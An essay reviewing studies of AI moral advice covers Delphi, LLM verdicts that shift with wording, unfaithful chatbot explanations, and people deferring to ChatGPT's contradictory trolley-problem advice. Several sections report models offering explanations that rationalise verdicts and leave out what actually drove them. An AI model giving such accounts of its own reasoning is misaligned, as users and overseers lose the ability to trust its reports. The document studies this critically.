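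They think averaging is the wrong way to arrive at a prescription. In a well-known contest, people guessed the weight of an ox, and the mean guess was very close to the truth. Averaging worked because the ox had a weight that somebody could check. Nobody can check a moral judgment in that way, so the average only shows the prevailing view, which may be a prejudice. Majorities in some parts of Europe hold anti-Roma views, and a model trained on judgments collected there could present those views as moral common sense. A model that outputs its most likely answer is closer to a majority vote than to a mean, but a minority with the better argument loses either way.

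Talat and colleagues add that societies revise their moral views through argument, and that Delphi gave people no reasons to dispute. A visitor who disagreed with a verdict could not find out which consideration had decided it. The visitor also could not hold anyone accountable, because crowdworkers can answer for their own judgments but did not make Delphi's new ones.

Some examples show how much a verdict without reasons can leave out. Delphi returned "you shouldn't" for both drinking coffee if you're Mormon and drinking coffee if you're pregnant. The first presumably reflects a religious rule and the second a health warning. It also called drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", though this isn't really a moral failing. Users who knew what kind of reason was behind a verdict could decide whether it applied to them.

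The point about prescription seems too broad to settle the matter, since friends and advice columnists prescribe all the time and few people want them to stop. But a friend can explain a judgment and may drop it after hearing a good reply. The complaint about debate is therefore more damaging to Delphi, and it would be weaker against a system that gave reasons. AI2 could also have avoided some of the trouble by having the page return real descriptions, such as "most of the Americans we asked would call this rude".

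### The researchers' reply

The 2025 paper is partly a response to the critics. Talat and colleagues had complained that the original work reflected almost nothing but the views of computer scientists, and a philosopher, Regina Rini, co-wrote the new version. Jiang and colleagues still describe Delphi as a prediction of people's judgments, and say that publishing the Norm Bank does not mean endorsing its contents. They also cite research that finds a good deal of moral agreement between societies, but they accept that crowds share prejudices that a model will pick up.

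The researchers' remedy is the reflective equilibrium of Rawls's later work, which needs principles as well as judgments about cases. Delphi had only the judgments, so they tried two ways of adding principles.

For the first, they selected 78,131 queries from the public page, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and asked crowdworkers to correct the wrong verdicts. Retraining on the corrections cut the share of human rights statements that the model rejected from 1.3% to 0.7%. The retraining does little to answer Talat and colleagues' criticism, since the corrections are still crowdworkers' opinions, on questions that the researchers chose more carefully.

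The second was a system that breaks a situation into parts. Given "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good", it collects separate Delphi verdicts on the genocide (negative) and on achieving a greater good (positive), and applies written rules such as "do not kill". It then identifies which verdicts contradict the others and chooses an overall judgment that fits the rest. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on morally charged trick questions from the public page but fell by 2.0 points on ordinary examples. A user can inspect the parts and see how they led to the result, but the Delphi verdicts among them still come without reasons.

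Jiang and colleagues conclude that Delphi "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" to everyday decisions. The people who distrusted it were right on that point. The researchers leave it to theorists and the public to debate whether a better system should ever give such advice.

### What users made of the missing reasons

In a later user study, participants questioned Delphi through either a web page or a humanlike robot, then judged its moral competence and trustworthiness. They rated both versions high on moral competence and considered them trustworthy. But they faulted Delphi for not justifying its decisions and were hesitant about relying on such systems in future.

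People here said they trusted an adviser but were still reluctant to use it, whereas some participants in Lit and colleagues' cybersecurity experiment followed a chatbot they did not trust. This reluctance may be partly because giving an adviser a high rating doesn't commit anyone to using it. The missing reasons may also have contributed, because someone who can't see why an adviser was right has little basis for expecting it to be right next time. But participants may also have felt that moral decisions were theirs to make, in which case reasons would not have made them more willing to use it.

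### Explanations from current chatbots

Today's chatbots usually do give reasons, but even persuasive reasons may not show how the model reached its verdict. One way to investigate whether they do is to change something that should make no difference and see whether the verdict changes.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, did this with 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?". They asked four models, all since replaced by newer ones, to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. The standard instructions asked for a verdict and then an explanation. On a sample of 100 unaltered posts, the researchers asked for the explanation first, and 22.8% of the verdicts changed.

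An LLM writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. If the verdict comes first, the explanation cannot have influenced it and is a defence of an answer already given. When the models wrote the explanation first, so that the verdict depended on it, they were slightly less likely to put all the blame on one side (67% of verdicts, compared with 71% when the verdict came first).

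The table shows how often verdicts changed. The first column is the share of posts on which three identical runs did not all produce the same verdict, which indicates how much verdicts vary by chance.

| | Identical runs | Explanation before verdict | Story retold from another point of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4% | 21% | 17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6% | 13% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13% | 27% | 27% |
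| Qwen2.5-72B | 10% | 30% | 30% |

The effect of order is probably smaller on a typical post. The researchers picked the 100 posts so that each of the four ways of assigning blame was equally common, and verdicts that blame everyone or no one are much less stable than the others. The retellings are harder to interpret than the change in the order of verdict and explanation, which has no bearing on who was to blame. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that moving a story into the third person can subtly alter how responsible someone seems.

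Trivial edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, changed only 7.5% of verdicts, about what chance would produce. The models therefore seem fairly robust to irrelevant details, but not to every change in how a narrator sounds. In one post, a man's girlfriend, who gets anxious after caffeine, asked him for a cup of Earl Grey, and he tried to discourage her. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the researchers replaced his closing question, about whether he was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

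According to their explanations, he was "paternalistic", or "judgmental and unsupportive", or had failed to respect her autonomy. Yet he had treated her exactly the same way in both versions. His confidence may be fair evidence about his attitude, so the new verdict is defensible, but the explanations cited conduct that the same models had excused before. A user who saw only the second answer would not know that one sentence had changed the verdict.

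Most people don't ask a chatbot for a verdict in a fixed format. When the researchers pasted in the story with no instructions, the share of responses blaming the narrator fell from 38% to 9%, and about a fifth gave no clear verdict. The drop is large, but these figures are less reliable because another model had to interpret the free-form answers, and human raters doing the same task agreed with each other only two-thirds of the time. A nurse who only tells her story may get a much gentler answer than one who asks the same model who is at fault.

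### Reasoning that users can see

Some newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This text can influence the verdict, so it might be a better guide to how the model reached it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four of these models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and 19.4% of their verdicts still changed when the researchers varied the presentation.

In 46% of the reasoning examined, the model went back to check its conclusion or consider an alternative. When models did this under all three sets of instructions, their verdicts agreed across the three only 38% of the time, compared with 76% when they never did it. The checking probably didn't cause the disagreement, since different models tended to check on the same difficult cases. A user who sees a model reconsider can infer that the question is hard, but not that the answer is sound.

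In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) examined the arguments models give. They had GPT-5 and two open models reason through 1,200 scenarios in four steps. Another model then divided 100 points among five ethical theories for each step, based on how much the text drew on each theory. The theory with the most points changed between consecutive steps 55% to 58% of the time, so a model might start by reasoning about duties and end by reasoning about consequences.

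The leading theory typically had only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small shift in emphasis was enough to change it. Such a change doesn't necessarily mean that the models use whatever argument is at hand. Mixing theories also seems to help, and thoughtful people combine duties and consequences too. In a separate test of six OpenAI models, accuracy fell from 61% to 53% when the researchers made them reason step by step within a single theory.

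Huang and colleagues also report a "faithfulness" score of about 0.19 out of 1, which reflects whether the scoring model rated each change of theory as justified, and with how much confidence. Human annotators, however, accepted 94% of the changes they judged. Neither number measures whether the reasoning left out something that had influenced the answer.

To measure how often explanations omit a cause, researchers have to know what drove the answer, and the surest way is to plant the cause themselves. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva planted causes, but they analysed how confidently the explanations were worded, not how often they mentioned the planted change. Their results still imply that omissions are fairly common, because if reversing the order changes a verdict, an explanation that discusses only the quarrel has left out part of the cause. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the explanations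 are rationalisations that depend on the verdict. Huang and colleagues cite earlier experiments that reached a similar conclusion about step-by-step reasoning. None of this work gives a dependable rate of omission for moral questions.

### Which kinds of opacity reasons can remove

Users may not understand an answer because it comes without reasons, because someone is keeping information from them, or because nobody can read the model's computation. Stated reasons deal with the first problem reasonably well. Suppose a chatbot tells the nurse to report her colleague because skipped checks let dosing errors through. She can find out whether that is true and decide whether it outweighs her friend's troubles at home. The reason is just as good if it played no part in producing the verdict, as a sound argument is still sound when the person making it has other motives. If the chatbot had said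 only "you should", she could have judged the advice only by the chatbot's track record.

A chatbot can mislead with true reasons if it leaves out the ones on the other side. If it had advised silence, it could have explained that advice just as fluently. The nurse can partly protect herself by asking for the best case against the advice, or by retelling the story as if it had happened to someone else and checking whether the verdict changes.

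Giving reasons does much less to address secrecy. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, 22.5% of verdicts changed. In a real product, the operator decides where to put the instructions, and users can't see that choice. Visible steps occasionally expose a hidden influence, as the searches displayed by the chatbot Grok did in a case described later, but users can't rely on this.

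The computation also stays unreadable. This matters less if the nurse weighs the reasons herself, because then she only needs them to be true and relevant. But if she plans to follow the verdict whatever the reasons, she needs to know whether the process that produced it is reliable, and a well-written explanation is poor evidence of that.

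## ChatGPT's contradictory moral advice and the effect of its reasons

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five others. They did this on 14 December 2022, two weeks after its release, varying the wording a little and starting a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. Unlike Delphi's verdicts, its answers came with a few sentences of argument that readers could weigh.

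The researchers kept six answers, three on each side, and showed them to people online a week later. They don't report how often ChatGPT took each side, so the contradiction may have been common or rare.

### One sacrifice, argued both ways

Each participant read one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Participants read a screenshot of one of ChatGPT's answers before giving their own judgment. Some screenshots attributed the answer to ChatGPT, and others attributed the same wording to a moral advisor.

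Advice moved people in both versions. For the bridge, the researchers restate the results in a follow-up paper, *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025). These are the shares of participants who thought the sacrifice was right:

| Named source | After advice to sacrifice the stranger | After advice not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63% | 25% |
| A moral advisor | 72% | 17% |

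Most people normally think it wrong to push the stranger, so a few sentences from ChatGPT were enough to turn a minority view into a majority one. Krügel and colleagues say that the advice had almost the same effect whether or not they named ChatGPT, but their table supports this less clearly. The advice made a difference of 38 percentage points under ChatGPT's name and 55 under the advisor's, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). In the switch version there was no sign of a gap.

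The effect is probably smaller among ordinary readers. The researchers recruited 1,851 Americans but, as planned, analysed only the 767 who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. Many people skim what a chatbot writes, and someone who can't remember the advice is unlikely to have followed it.

Most participants (80%) thought they would have made the same judgment without the advice, but only 67% thought the same of the other participants. Most of the people who denied being influenced could have been right. If 44% of people would approve of pushing the stranger without any advice, ChatGPT would need to change only 19 judgments in every 100, in either direction, to produce the 63% and 25% approval rates.

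The stronger evidence comes from participants' estimates of how they would have judged without the advice. If people could discount the advice, these estimates would have been much the same whichever advice they had read. In fact, the estimates leaned towards the advice, and when the source was ChatGPT, they leaned about as far as the real judgments did. Krügel and colleagues conclude that participants had adopted ChatGPT's more or less random position as their own.

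### Advice with the argument removed

The researchers considered ChatGPT's arguments well phrased but shallow. To test whether the arguments had persuaded participants, they ran the follow-up in May 2023 with 1,269 people and a single sacrificial dilemma. Some participants read a recommendation with a short justification, and others read the recommendation alone. With or without a justification, between 70% and 77% approved of the sacrifice after ChatGPT recommended it, and between 23% and 27% approved after ChatGPT recommended against it. Removing the justification did not change the moral advisor's influence either.

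Krügel and colleagues suggest that people follow advice because it offers an easy way out of a dilemma. On this view, chatbots worsen a human weakness by making advice on almost any subject easy to get. The researchers also claim that readers accept the advice first and then rationalise doing so by judging its argument plausible.

Plausibility ratings can't establish that order, because readers would give the same answers whether they found the argument plausible before or after following it. The influence of the bare recommendation is better evidence, since those readers were given no argument. But they could easily have supplied one, because anyone who has just read about five people on a track knows the case for saving them. A recommendation to save them might remind a reader of that case, and a reader who is moved by it is weighing a reason, even though the adviser never stated it. *Justification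 optional*, the version published in 2026, is more cautious than the preprint and says only that advice "might" offer an escape.

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) extended the original experiment to other kinds of decision, with 1,925 participants across two studies. ChatGPT's advice influenced participants about as much as an expert's, although it did not change some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions. People with a strong fear of being wrong were easier to influence, which fits the idea that advice relieves them of a difficult choice. Participants' trust in AI was unrelated to how much the advice influenced them.

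### A laptop promised to an uncle

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used conflicts that a chatbot user might ask about, unlike the choice of whether to push a stranger off a bridge, which few people will ever face. In one, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then discovers that it would sell for $300 online.

GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each side. The selfish advice called the online price a fair market opportunity, listed uses for the extra $100 and predicted that the uncle would understand. The altruistic advice said that keeping the promise would strengthen the relationship and build trust.

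In the first study, 189 people in the UK read six dilemmas of this kind. Some believed the advice came from ChatGPT, and others from Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy. They marked what should be done on a 100-point slider from the selfish option to the altruistic one. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. The name of the adviser made no detectable difference.

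Participants moved about as far towards ChatGPT's advice as towards Shields's, but they rated Shields as more reliable (58 versus 51 out of 100). They also rated him as more trustworthy, though only when the advice was altruistic.

With 189 participants, "about as far" is a rough estimate. The data are consistent with one adviser moving people ten points further than the other, a difference equal to most of the effect. The study also had no group that answered without advice, so it doesn't show whether the selfish advice, the altruistic advice or both moved people.

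### An adviser that had just talked nonsense

In the second study, Landes and colleagues had 490 people answer a dilemma, try out an adviser, and answer again. The dilemma was either the laptop or a similar one about a used car. The adviser, "AdviceAI", was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to give some participants very useful advice and the rest advice that looked useful but wasn't. When one participant in the second group asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share of a project, AdviceAI recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant.

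After two answers like this, participants rated the bad adviser's quality at −33 and the good one's at 38, on a scale from −50 to 50. They then returned to their original dilemma and read one of the passages from the first study, believing AdviceAI had just written it.

The bad adviser was as persuasive as the good one. Answers given after selfish advice differed from those given after altruistic advice by 24 points among people who had encountered the good adviser and by 29 points among people who had encountered the bad one. The 5-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Selfish advice influenced people more than altruistic advice did, even though they thought less of an adviser that gave it.

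Participants had noticed the dancing and the potted plants. At the end of the study they still rated the bad adviser as less trustworthy and said they were less willing to follow it. But a single sensible answer had raised its quality rating from −33 to about 1. The higher rating is fair in a way, because the passage about the laptop was sensible, and a promise to an uncle matters just as much when an unreliable adviser brings it up.

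Ignoring the adviser's record makes sense for people who weigh the reasons themselves, but much less for those who take the adviser's word for it. The second study provided no way to tell which the participants were doing.

### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

The third study was meant to separate the two. All 663 participants saw the good version of AdviceAI and then read advice to take the selfish option, such as selling the laptop online. One group read the advice with good reasons. Another read it with a neutral restatement of the situation, which made it about as long as the first group's passage. The last group read it with absurd reasons, for example that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price.

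| Reasons given for the selfish option | Average change in participants' answers |
|---|---|
| Good reasons | about 10 points towards the selfish option |
| No reasons | 7 points towards the selfish option |
| Absurd reasons | 7 points towards the altruistic option |

Good reasons and no reasons did not differ statistically significantly in how far they moved people's answers. People who read the good reasons said they had rethought their answer more, and they rated AdviceAI as more trustworthy, but neither difference was clearly reflected in how far their answers moved. The absurd reasons seem to have moved people in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal when they registered the study, and they advise treating it cautiously.

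The researchers infer that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and defer to it if nothing looks badly wrong. Participants judged each answer separately, which would explain why an earlier recommendation of interpretive dance didn't count against later advice about a laptop.

The evidence that good reasons add nothing is weaker than it looks. Landes and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of about nine points (a quarter of a standard deviation), so they could easily have missed an effect of three points. The version with no reasons also still mentioned the main reason to break the promise, which is that the laptop could sell for $300. Participants who read it might have been thinking again about the money.

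An absurd reason is also easy to reject. The case that people defer to ChatGPT would be much stronger if a poor reason that sounded respectable, such as the rudeness of the nurse's colleague, had shifted their judgments just as much.

The shifts were also modest. Even after advice to choose the selfish option, with good reasons or none, the average answer was 17 points on the altruistic side of the midpoint. The advice made people somewhat less sure that they shouldn't sell the laptop online, but most still weren't persuaded to sell it.

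### Choosing an adviser and letting it act

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (November 2026) seems to show that people care whose reasons an adviser uses, which they would probably not care much about if reasons hardly mattered to them. Its 121 participants, from the US and the UK, filled in a questionnaire about their values. The researchers used the results to build three advisers for each participant, who compared the advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas.

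One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a presentation. For a participant who cared more about kindness than achievement, the first adviser recommended the party because being there shows care for the friend. The second also recommended the party, but because going is good for one's reputation. The third recommended staying at home because caring for a friend includes not overextending oneself.

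When participants chose which adviser they would want to ask, 40% of the time they picked the one that reasoned from their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. They picked the adviser that matched both their values and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time. The researchers suggest that people may welcome an alternative view if it starts from something they care about.

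A simpler explanation is that participants picked an adviser that agreed with them. The researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire and never asked what the person would actually do. Someone who values kindness may still want to stay at home and prepare. In each dilemma, two advisers recommended the inferred decision and the third recommended the other option. If those inferences were right 60% of the time, participants choosing an adviser they agreed with would pick the third 40% of the time and one of the other two 60% of the time. The third adviser actually got 40% of the choices, and the other two got 31% and 29%.

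On this reading, the study provides little evidence that reasons matter. The first two advisers recommended the same thing for different reasons, and participants picked them almost equally often. The researchers' explanation may still be right, but to test it they would need to know what each participant wanted to do.

Participants then chose advisers for new tasks, this time without seeing what the advisers would say. Their earlier preference disappeared, and no adviser was a clear favourite. They could also refuse all the advisers, and did so in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of those about letting an adviser draft a message for them to review, and 38% of those about letting one act for them.

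The most informative comparison is between consulting an adviser and letting it act, because both used the same six tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates. Many people who would ask an adviser about a task would not let it carry the task out. People with the strongest values were the most likely to refuse to consult any adviser, doing so 17% of the time, compared with 5% for people whose values were more evenly balanced. All of these choices were hypothetical.

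### How distrusted advice can still influence people

These results are compatible if people are more careful when deciding whether to use an adviser than when reading its advice. Asking people whether to let an AI screen job candidates brings doubts about AI to mind, but someone marking a slider about the laptop is thinking about the uncle. They may still distrust the adviser and say so if asked, but the slider doesn't prompt them to correct for the adviser's influence. Refusing to let an adviser act is therefore poor evidence that its advice would have no effect.

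Lack of feedback explains only part of the gap. In the quizzes that Jones and colleagues ran, people learned to resist an assistant that was always wrong, but only if they saw the correct answers. Users of the bad AdviceAI didn't need an answer key to recognise its advice as nonsense, yet it still persuaded them later. The difference may be that quiz players often can't judge an argument about physics or probability, so the assistant's record is the best evidence they have, while everyone can judge an argument about keeping a promise, or at least feels able to.

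The same difference might explain why arguments seem to matter more in quizzes. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues found that full conversations persuaded people substantially more than a one-line hint that only stated an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and prepared answers from an imaginary chatbot called Theta. Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, both right and wrong ones.

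Readers can learn something new from an explanation of a factual answer, but reasons for keeping a promise mostly repeat what they already know. If so, reasons should matter more in moral questions that depend on unfamiliar facts. The nurse may not know how often skipped medication checks lead to a wrong dose, and an answer that included this could change her view when "report him" alone would not. Landes and colleagues instead predict that people may be particularly likely to defer in complicated cases, such as those in medicine.

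### What is wrong with deferring to a moral adviser

People defer to others all the time, often sensibly. Landes and colleagues give the example of someone who believes a physicist that there are more than four phases of matter. Hardly anyone can check this, and the physicist is in a position to know. They contrast this with a friend who advises against buying an expensive mountain bike because the buyer only wants to cycle five flat miles to work. The friend may know nothing about bikes, but the buyer can see that the reason is good without trusting the friend at all. A person might also be swayed partly by the reason and partly by trust in the friend.

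Many philosophers think that deference is worse in ethics than in physics. It seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a priest or an ethics professor said so. One objection is that the person who defers learns nothing. If a nurse reports a colleague for skipping a check only because a chatbot told her to, she can't explain the decision to him, and she won't know what to do next month when somebody skips a less important one. Another objection is that the decision isn't really hers, although she will lose a friend over it.

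Defenders of artificial moral advisers can reply that patients care more about the right decision than about the nurse's moral education. If an adviser were more reliable than the nurse, deferring to it could protect them. Landes and colleagues answer that current language models are especially unsuitable for deference, because they produce likely text without any commitment to truth. This goes a little too far, because a thermometer has no commitment to truth either, and people rightly rely on it.

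But people rely on a thermometer because it has been accurate, and they throw it away when it breaks. The best argument for deferring to an adviser is that it has been reliable, so deference is hard to defend when people defer regardless of the adviser's record. If the participants who had encountered the bad AdviceAI were deferring, they were deferring to an adviser they had just seen fail.

Deference also gives power to whoever controls the recommendation. If Landes and colleagues are right, a company or hospital could steer the nurse with a recommendation that has nothing obviously wrong with it, without inventing a convincing argument.

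### Contradictions that users see and contradictions they miss

Users who notice a contradiction sometimes lose trust. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer factual questions with ChatGPT's help. One remarked that it didn't answer simple questions consistently and said, "I don't trust it as much." In the main experiment, people were less likely to rely on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so this result rests on very few examples.

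*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) reports a rare case in which people saw a moral adviser reverse its advice. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked with an assistant, which was a humanlike robot for 41 of them and a person for the rest. They then considered an imaginary war in which sacrificing civilians and sparing soldiers would minimise total deaths. The assistant first recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 cadets moved towards that option. It then recommended minimising civilian deaths, even if more soldiers died, and 28 of those 30 cadets moved again.

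The adviser still influenced the cadets after it reversed its recommendation, but those who changed their answers again may not have been obeying it. Sixteen of the 30 went back to exactly the answer they had given before any advice. Most cadets had leaned towards protecting civilians from the start, so the new advice allowed them to return to their own view. Mentions of trust in the adviser fell from 18% to 9% after the reversal. The contradiction may have reduced trust in the adviser, or people defending their original opinion may only have had less need to mention it. The study can't separate these explanations because everyone received the two recommendations in the same order.

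In Wolff's *What Should (A)I Do?* (2026), 361 participants read one piece of advice from an AI and one from a human for each of four dilemmas. When the two disagreed, participants favoured neither source overall. They were more likely to follow the AI if they had found it helpful. Contradictory advice did not lead them to reject both advisers, perhaps because people expect two advisers to disagree sometimes.

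How much a contradiction should reduce a user's trust depends on the question. A chatbot that gives two different dates for the same battle has made a mistake, but arguments both for and against pushing the stranger may reflect real disagreement among thoughtful people. ChatGPT's answers were at fault because each gave arguments for only one side, so a reader couldn't tell that another conversation might have produced the opposite advice. A user with calibrated trust who saw both answers would give little weight to either recommendation, but could still learn from the arguments.

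Krügel and colleagues showed each participant one answer, which is also what most users see. Suppose two nurses on the same ward ask the same chatbot about the same colleague. It tells one to report him and the other to leave it alone, and each finds her answer sensible. Unless they compare answers, they have no reason to trust the chatbot less than if its advice were consistent. If each also believes she would have reached that conclusion on her own, she has no reason to ask again.

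Krügel and colleagues want chatbots to either decline such questions or set out the arguments on both sides, but they doubt that this will be enough. Developers can easily train a chatbot to recognise the trolley problem, but everyday dilemmas are more varied and harder to spot. A chatbot might treat the nurse's question as one about workplace procedure and tell her what to do, and she would not know that it had missed the dilemma.

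## The same moral advice from a human and from an AI

Suppose someone advises the nurse to report her colleague because patients' safety matters more than friendship. She might react differently to this advice from a retired ward sister than from a chatbot. To isolate the effect of the source, researchers tell some participants that the advice came from a human and others that the same advice came from an AI, as Krügel and colleagues did with ChatGPT's answers. Any difference in the ratings must then come from what people believe about the source.

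Much of this work builds on Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), which found that people did not want machines to make moral decisions in areas such as driving, parole and medicine. They seemed to object because they believed machines have no inner experience.

### Advice about a crying baby

In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) examined machines that give moral advice rather than make decisions. They ran four studies with 2,604 people in the UK. In the first, 1,008 participants each considered two dilemmas in which killing one person would save several.

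In some of the dilemmas, the death is the means of saving the others. In one, someone hiding in a cellar with other people has to decide whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find them. In another, the only way to prevent a deadly pile-up is to crash into a motorcyclist. In the remaining dilemmas, the death is a side effect, as when someone redirects poisonous gas from a hospital room with several people to a room with one.

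Participants gave their own view and then read an adviser's. Half the advice was utilitarian and endorsed the killing for the greater good. The other half was deontological, meaning it followed duties and rights even when that led to worse outcomes, and rejected the killing because "killing people is just wrong". Some participants read that their advisers were human experts with extensive training, and others read that theirs were artificial advisers based on the latest machine learning.

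People trusted the AI less than a human who gave the same advice. They were also less willing to trust it on other issues, and would blame someone more for following its advice. A second study, with 1,030 people, had similar results. The table shows the effect of the human label as standardised coefficients, which are roughly differences in standard deviations. A positive number means a higher rating for the human.

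| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the adviser | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Willingness to trust the adviser on other issues | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Blame for someone who follows the advice | −0.22 | −0.11 |

These effects are fairly small. If trust ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a coefficient of 0.29 would be less than half a point on the seven-point scale. The gap also varied with the dilemma. In the first study, after adjusting for how far participants agreed with the advice, it was 0.32 when the death was a side effect and 0.14 when it was the means. Participants trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones but still tended to rate them above the midpoint of the scale.

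The AI advisers were imaginary, and Myers and Everett avoided making them look like ChatGPT. This kept opinions about one product out of the results, but it meant participants were rating an idea of AI rather than an assistant they had used.

### The penalty for utilitarian advice

Participants in the first study trusted utilitarian advisers less when the death was the means of saving the others, but more when it was a side effect. This difference largely follows participants' own opinions, since about 70% favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect dilemmas, while opinion on the baby and the motorcyclist was almost evenly split. Agreement with the advice predicted trust much more strongly than the human label did, with coefficients of about 0.5. Once Myers and Everett adjusted for agreement, deontological advisers were trusted only slightly more (0.09) in both kinds of dilemma.

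The second study replaced the side-effect dilemmas with two about helping. In one, Janet has planned to spend a week building houses for a charity, but her mother is stuck at home after an operation and feels lonely. In the other, Simon can give money either to a charity that fights malaria abroad or to a fund that will buy a guide dog for his son's classmate. The utilitarian adviser recommended building the houses and giving to the malaria charity, and the deontological adviser recommended helping the mother and the classmate.

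Participants in this study trusted deontological advisers much more than utilitarian ones (a difference of 0.42), and this difference was larger than the effect of labelling an adviser as human. But about two-thirds of participants themselves shared the deontological view that Janet should stay with her mother or Simon should pay for the dog. After adjusting for participants' agreement with the advice, Myers and Everett found no clear trust penalty for utilitarian advice about helping. A small penalty (0.11) remained for advice to kill the baby or the motorcyclist, and it was larger for human advisers than for AI ones.

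So people probably lose trust in advisers who give utilitarian advice mostly because they disagree with the advice. Earlier research offers an explanation for the rest of the loss. People use moral judgments to choose friends and partners, and someone who would kill one person to save five may seem less predictable, or less committed to friends they might have to sacrifice. Few people are considering an AI as a friend, so this worries them less, which may be why AI advisers lost less trust than humans for recommending the killing.

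Myers and Everett suggest this could be useful, since an AI adviser could raise a harsh option worth considering that a human would be embarrassed to mention. They also worry that developers who know about the penalty might steer their systems away from utilitarian advice even when it is better. This would increase users' trust in an assistant while making it less trustworthy.

### What people expect an AI to recommend

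In the second study, Myers and Everett also asked participants how surprising they found the advice. People were more surprised by deontological advice when it came from an AI, and by utilitarian advice when it came from a human.

The last of the four studies tested this expectation by hiding the labels. Its 377 participants read about James, who works in a small company. An armed man has planted explosives in the building and will set them off unless James kills a randomly chosen colleague, which would save the other five. One variation replaced James with a woman called Julie, and another raised the number of people saved from five to about 1,000. Participants saw how four advisers responded to all three versions, then guessed which was most likely to be an AI and which was most likely to be human.

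Participants most trusted the adviser that always opposed the killing, which was also the one they most often took for a human (38.2%). When asked which adviser was most likely to be an AI, 48.5% picked the one that always recommended the killing. They least trusted an adviser that recommended killing only when the person deciding was a woman. They trusted an adviser that changed its recommendation only to save 1,000 people no more than the one that always recommended killing, even though the number of lives at stake matters.

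Myers and Everett conclude that people are averse to AI advisers because they expect them to be consistently utilitarian rather than erratic. But in an earlier study in the same series, which had no adviser that always recommended killing, the 189 participants thought the erratic adviser was the most likely to be an AI. People may hold both stereotypes and find the utilitarian one more convincing when they can choose between them.

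The stereotype that AI is utilitarian did not fit ChatGPT's contradictory advice about the trolley problem. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* notes that little research has compared the utilitarian and deontological tendencies of AI systems with those of people. Most people therefore probably formed this stereotype without seeing much evidence for it.

After agreeing with a single piece of advice, people expected to agree with the adviser again if it was human, but still expected to disagree later if it was an AI. The difference was small (coefficients of 0.10 and 0.19 in the first two studies), but it suggests that assistants will have trouble winning trust by telling users what they already think. Myers and Everett describe it as a belief that good advice is more likely to be a fluke when it comes from an AI.

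There is reason for this caution. The nurse has known many people, so if someone puts patients before friends, she can roughly guess what else they believe. She has no such experience with an unfamiliar AI system. A chatbot's moral verdicts can also depend on how someone describes the situation, so one sensible answer is weaker evidence that the next will be sensible than it would be from most people.

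### Less trust, but the same movement

The gap in trust also appears outside the UK. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, who generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. They still tended to move their own judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. Landes and colleagues found a similar mismatch between trust and influence in their first study.

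Whether people consider human or AI advisers more competent may differ between countries. In an experiment summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, participants in OECD countries, most of which are wealthy, had more capacity trust in AI advisers, while participants in India had more capacity trust in human advisers. The differences in overall and moral trust were small.

People may also find it easier to give up a utilitarian judgment than to adopt one. In the last experiment of his dissertation, Wolff had participants make a decision, read advice and decide again. Many changed their minds when the advice opposed their first choice, particularly if they had first endorsed sacrificing someone. AI and human advice had comparable effects. People who reluctantly chose the sacrifice may welcome a reason to reconsider, whether it comes from a human or an AI.

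*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) compared AI advice with pressure from a human majority. When the AI gave reasons for its recommendations, people followed them about as often as they followed the majority, but the two kinds of conformity had different causes. People facing a human majority answered differently in public and in private, whereas those who read the AI's reasoning seemed to have changed their judgments. This makes sense because people don't need to save face in front of software. If so, the nurse may be more likely to keep a view she got from a chatbot than one she adopted to avoid conflict in the staff room.

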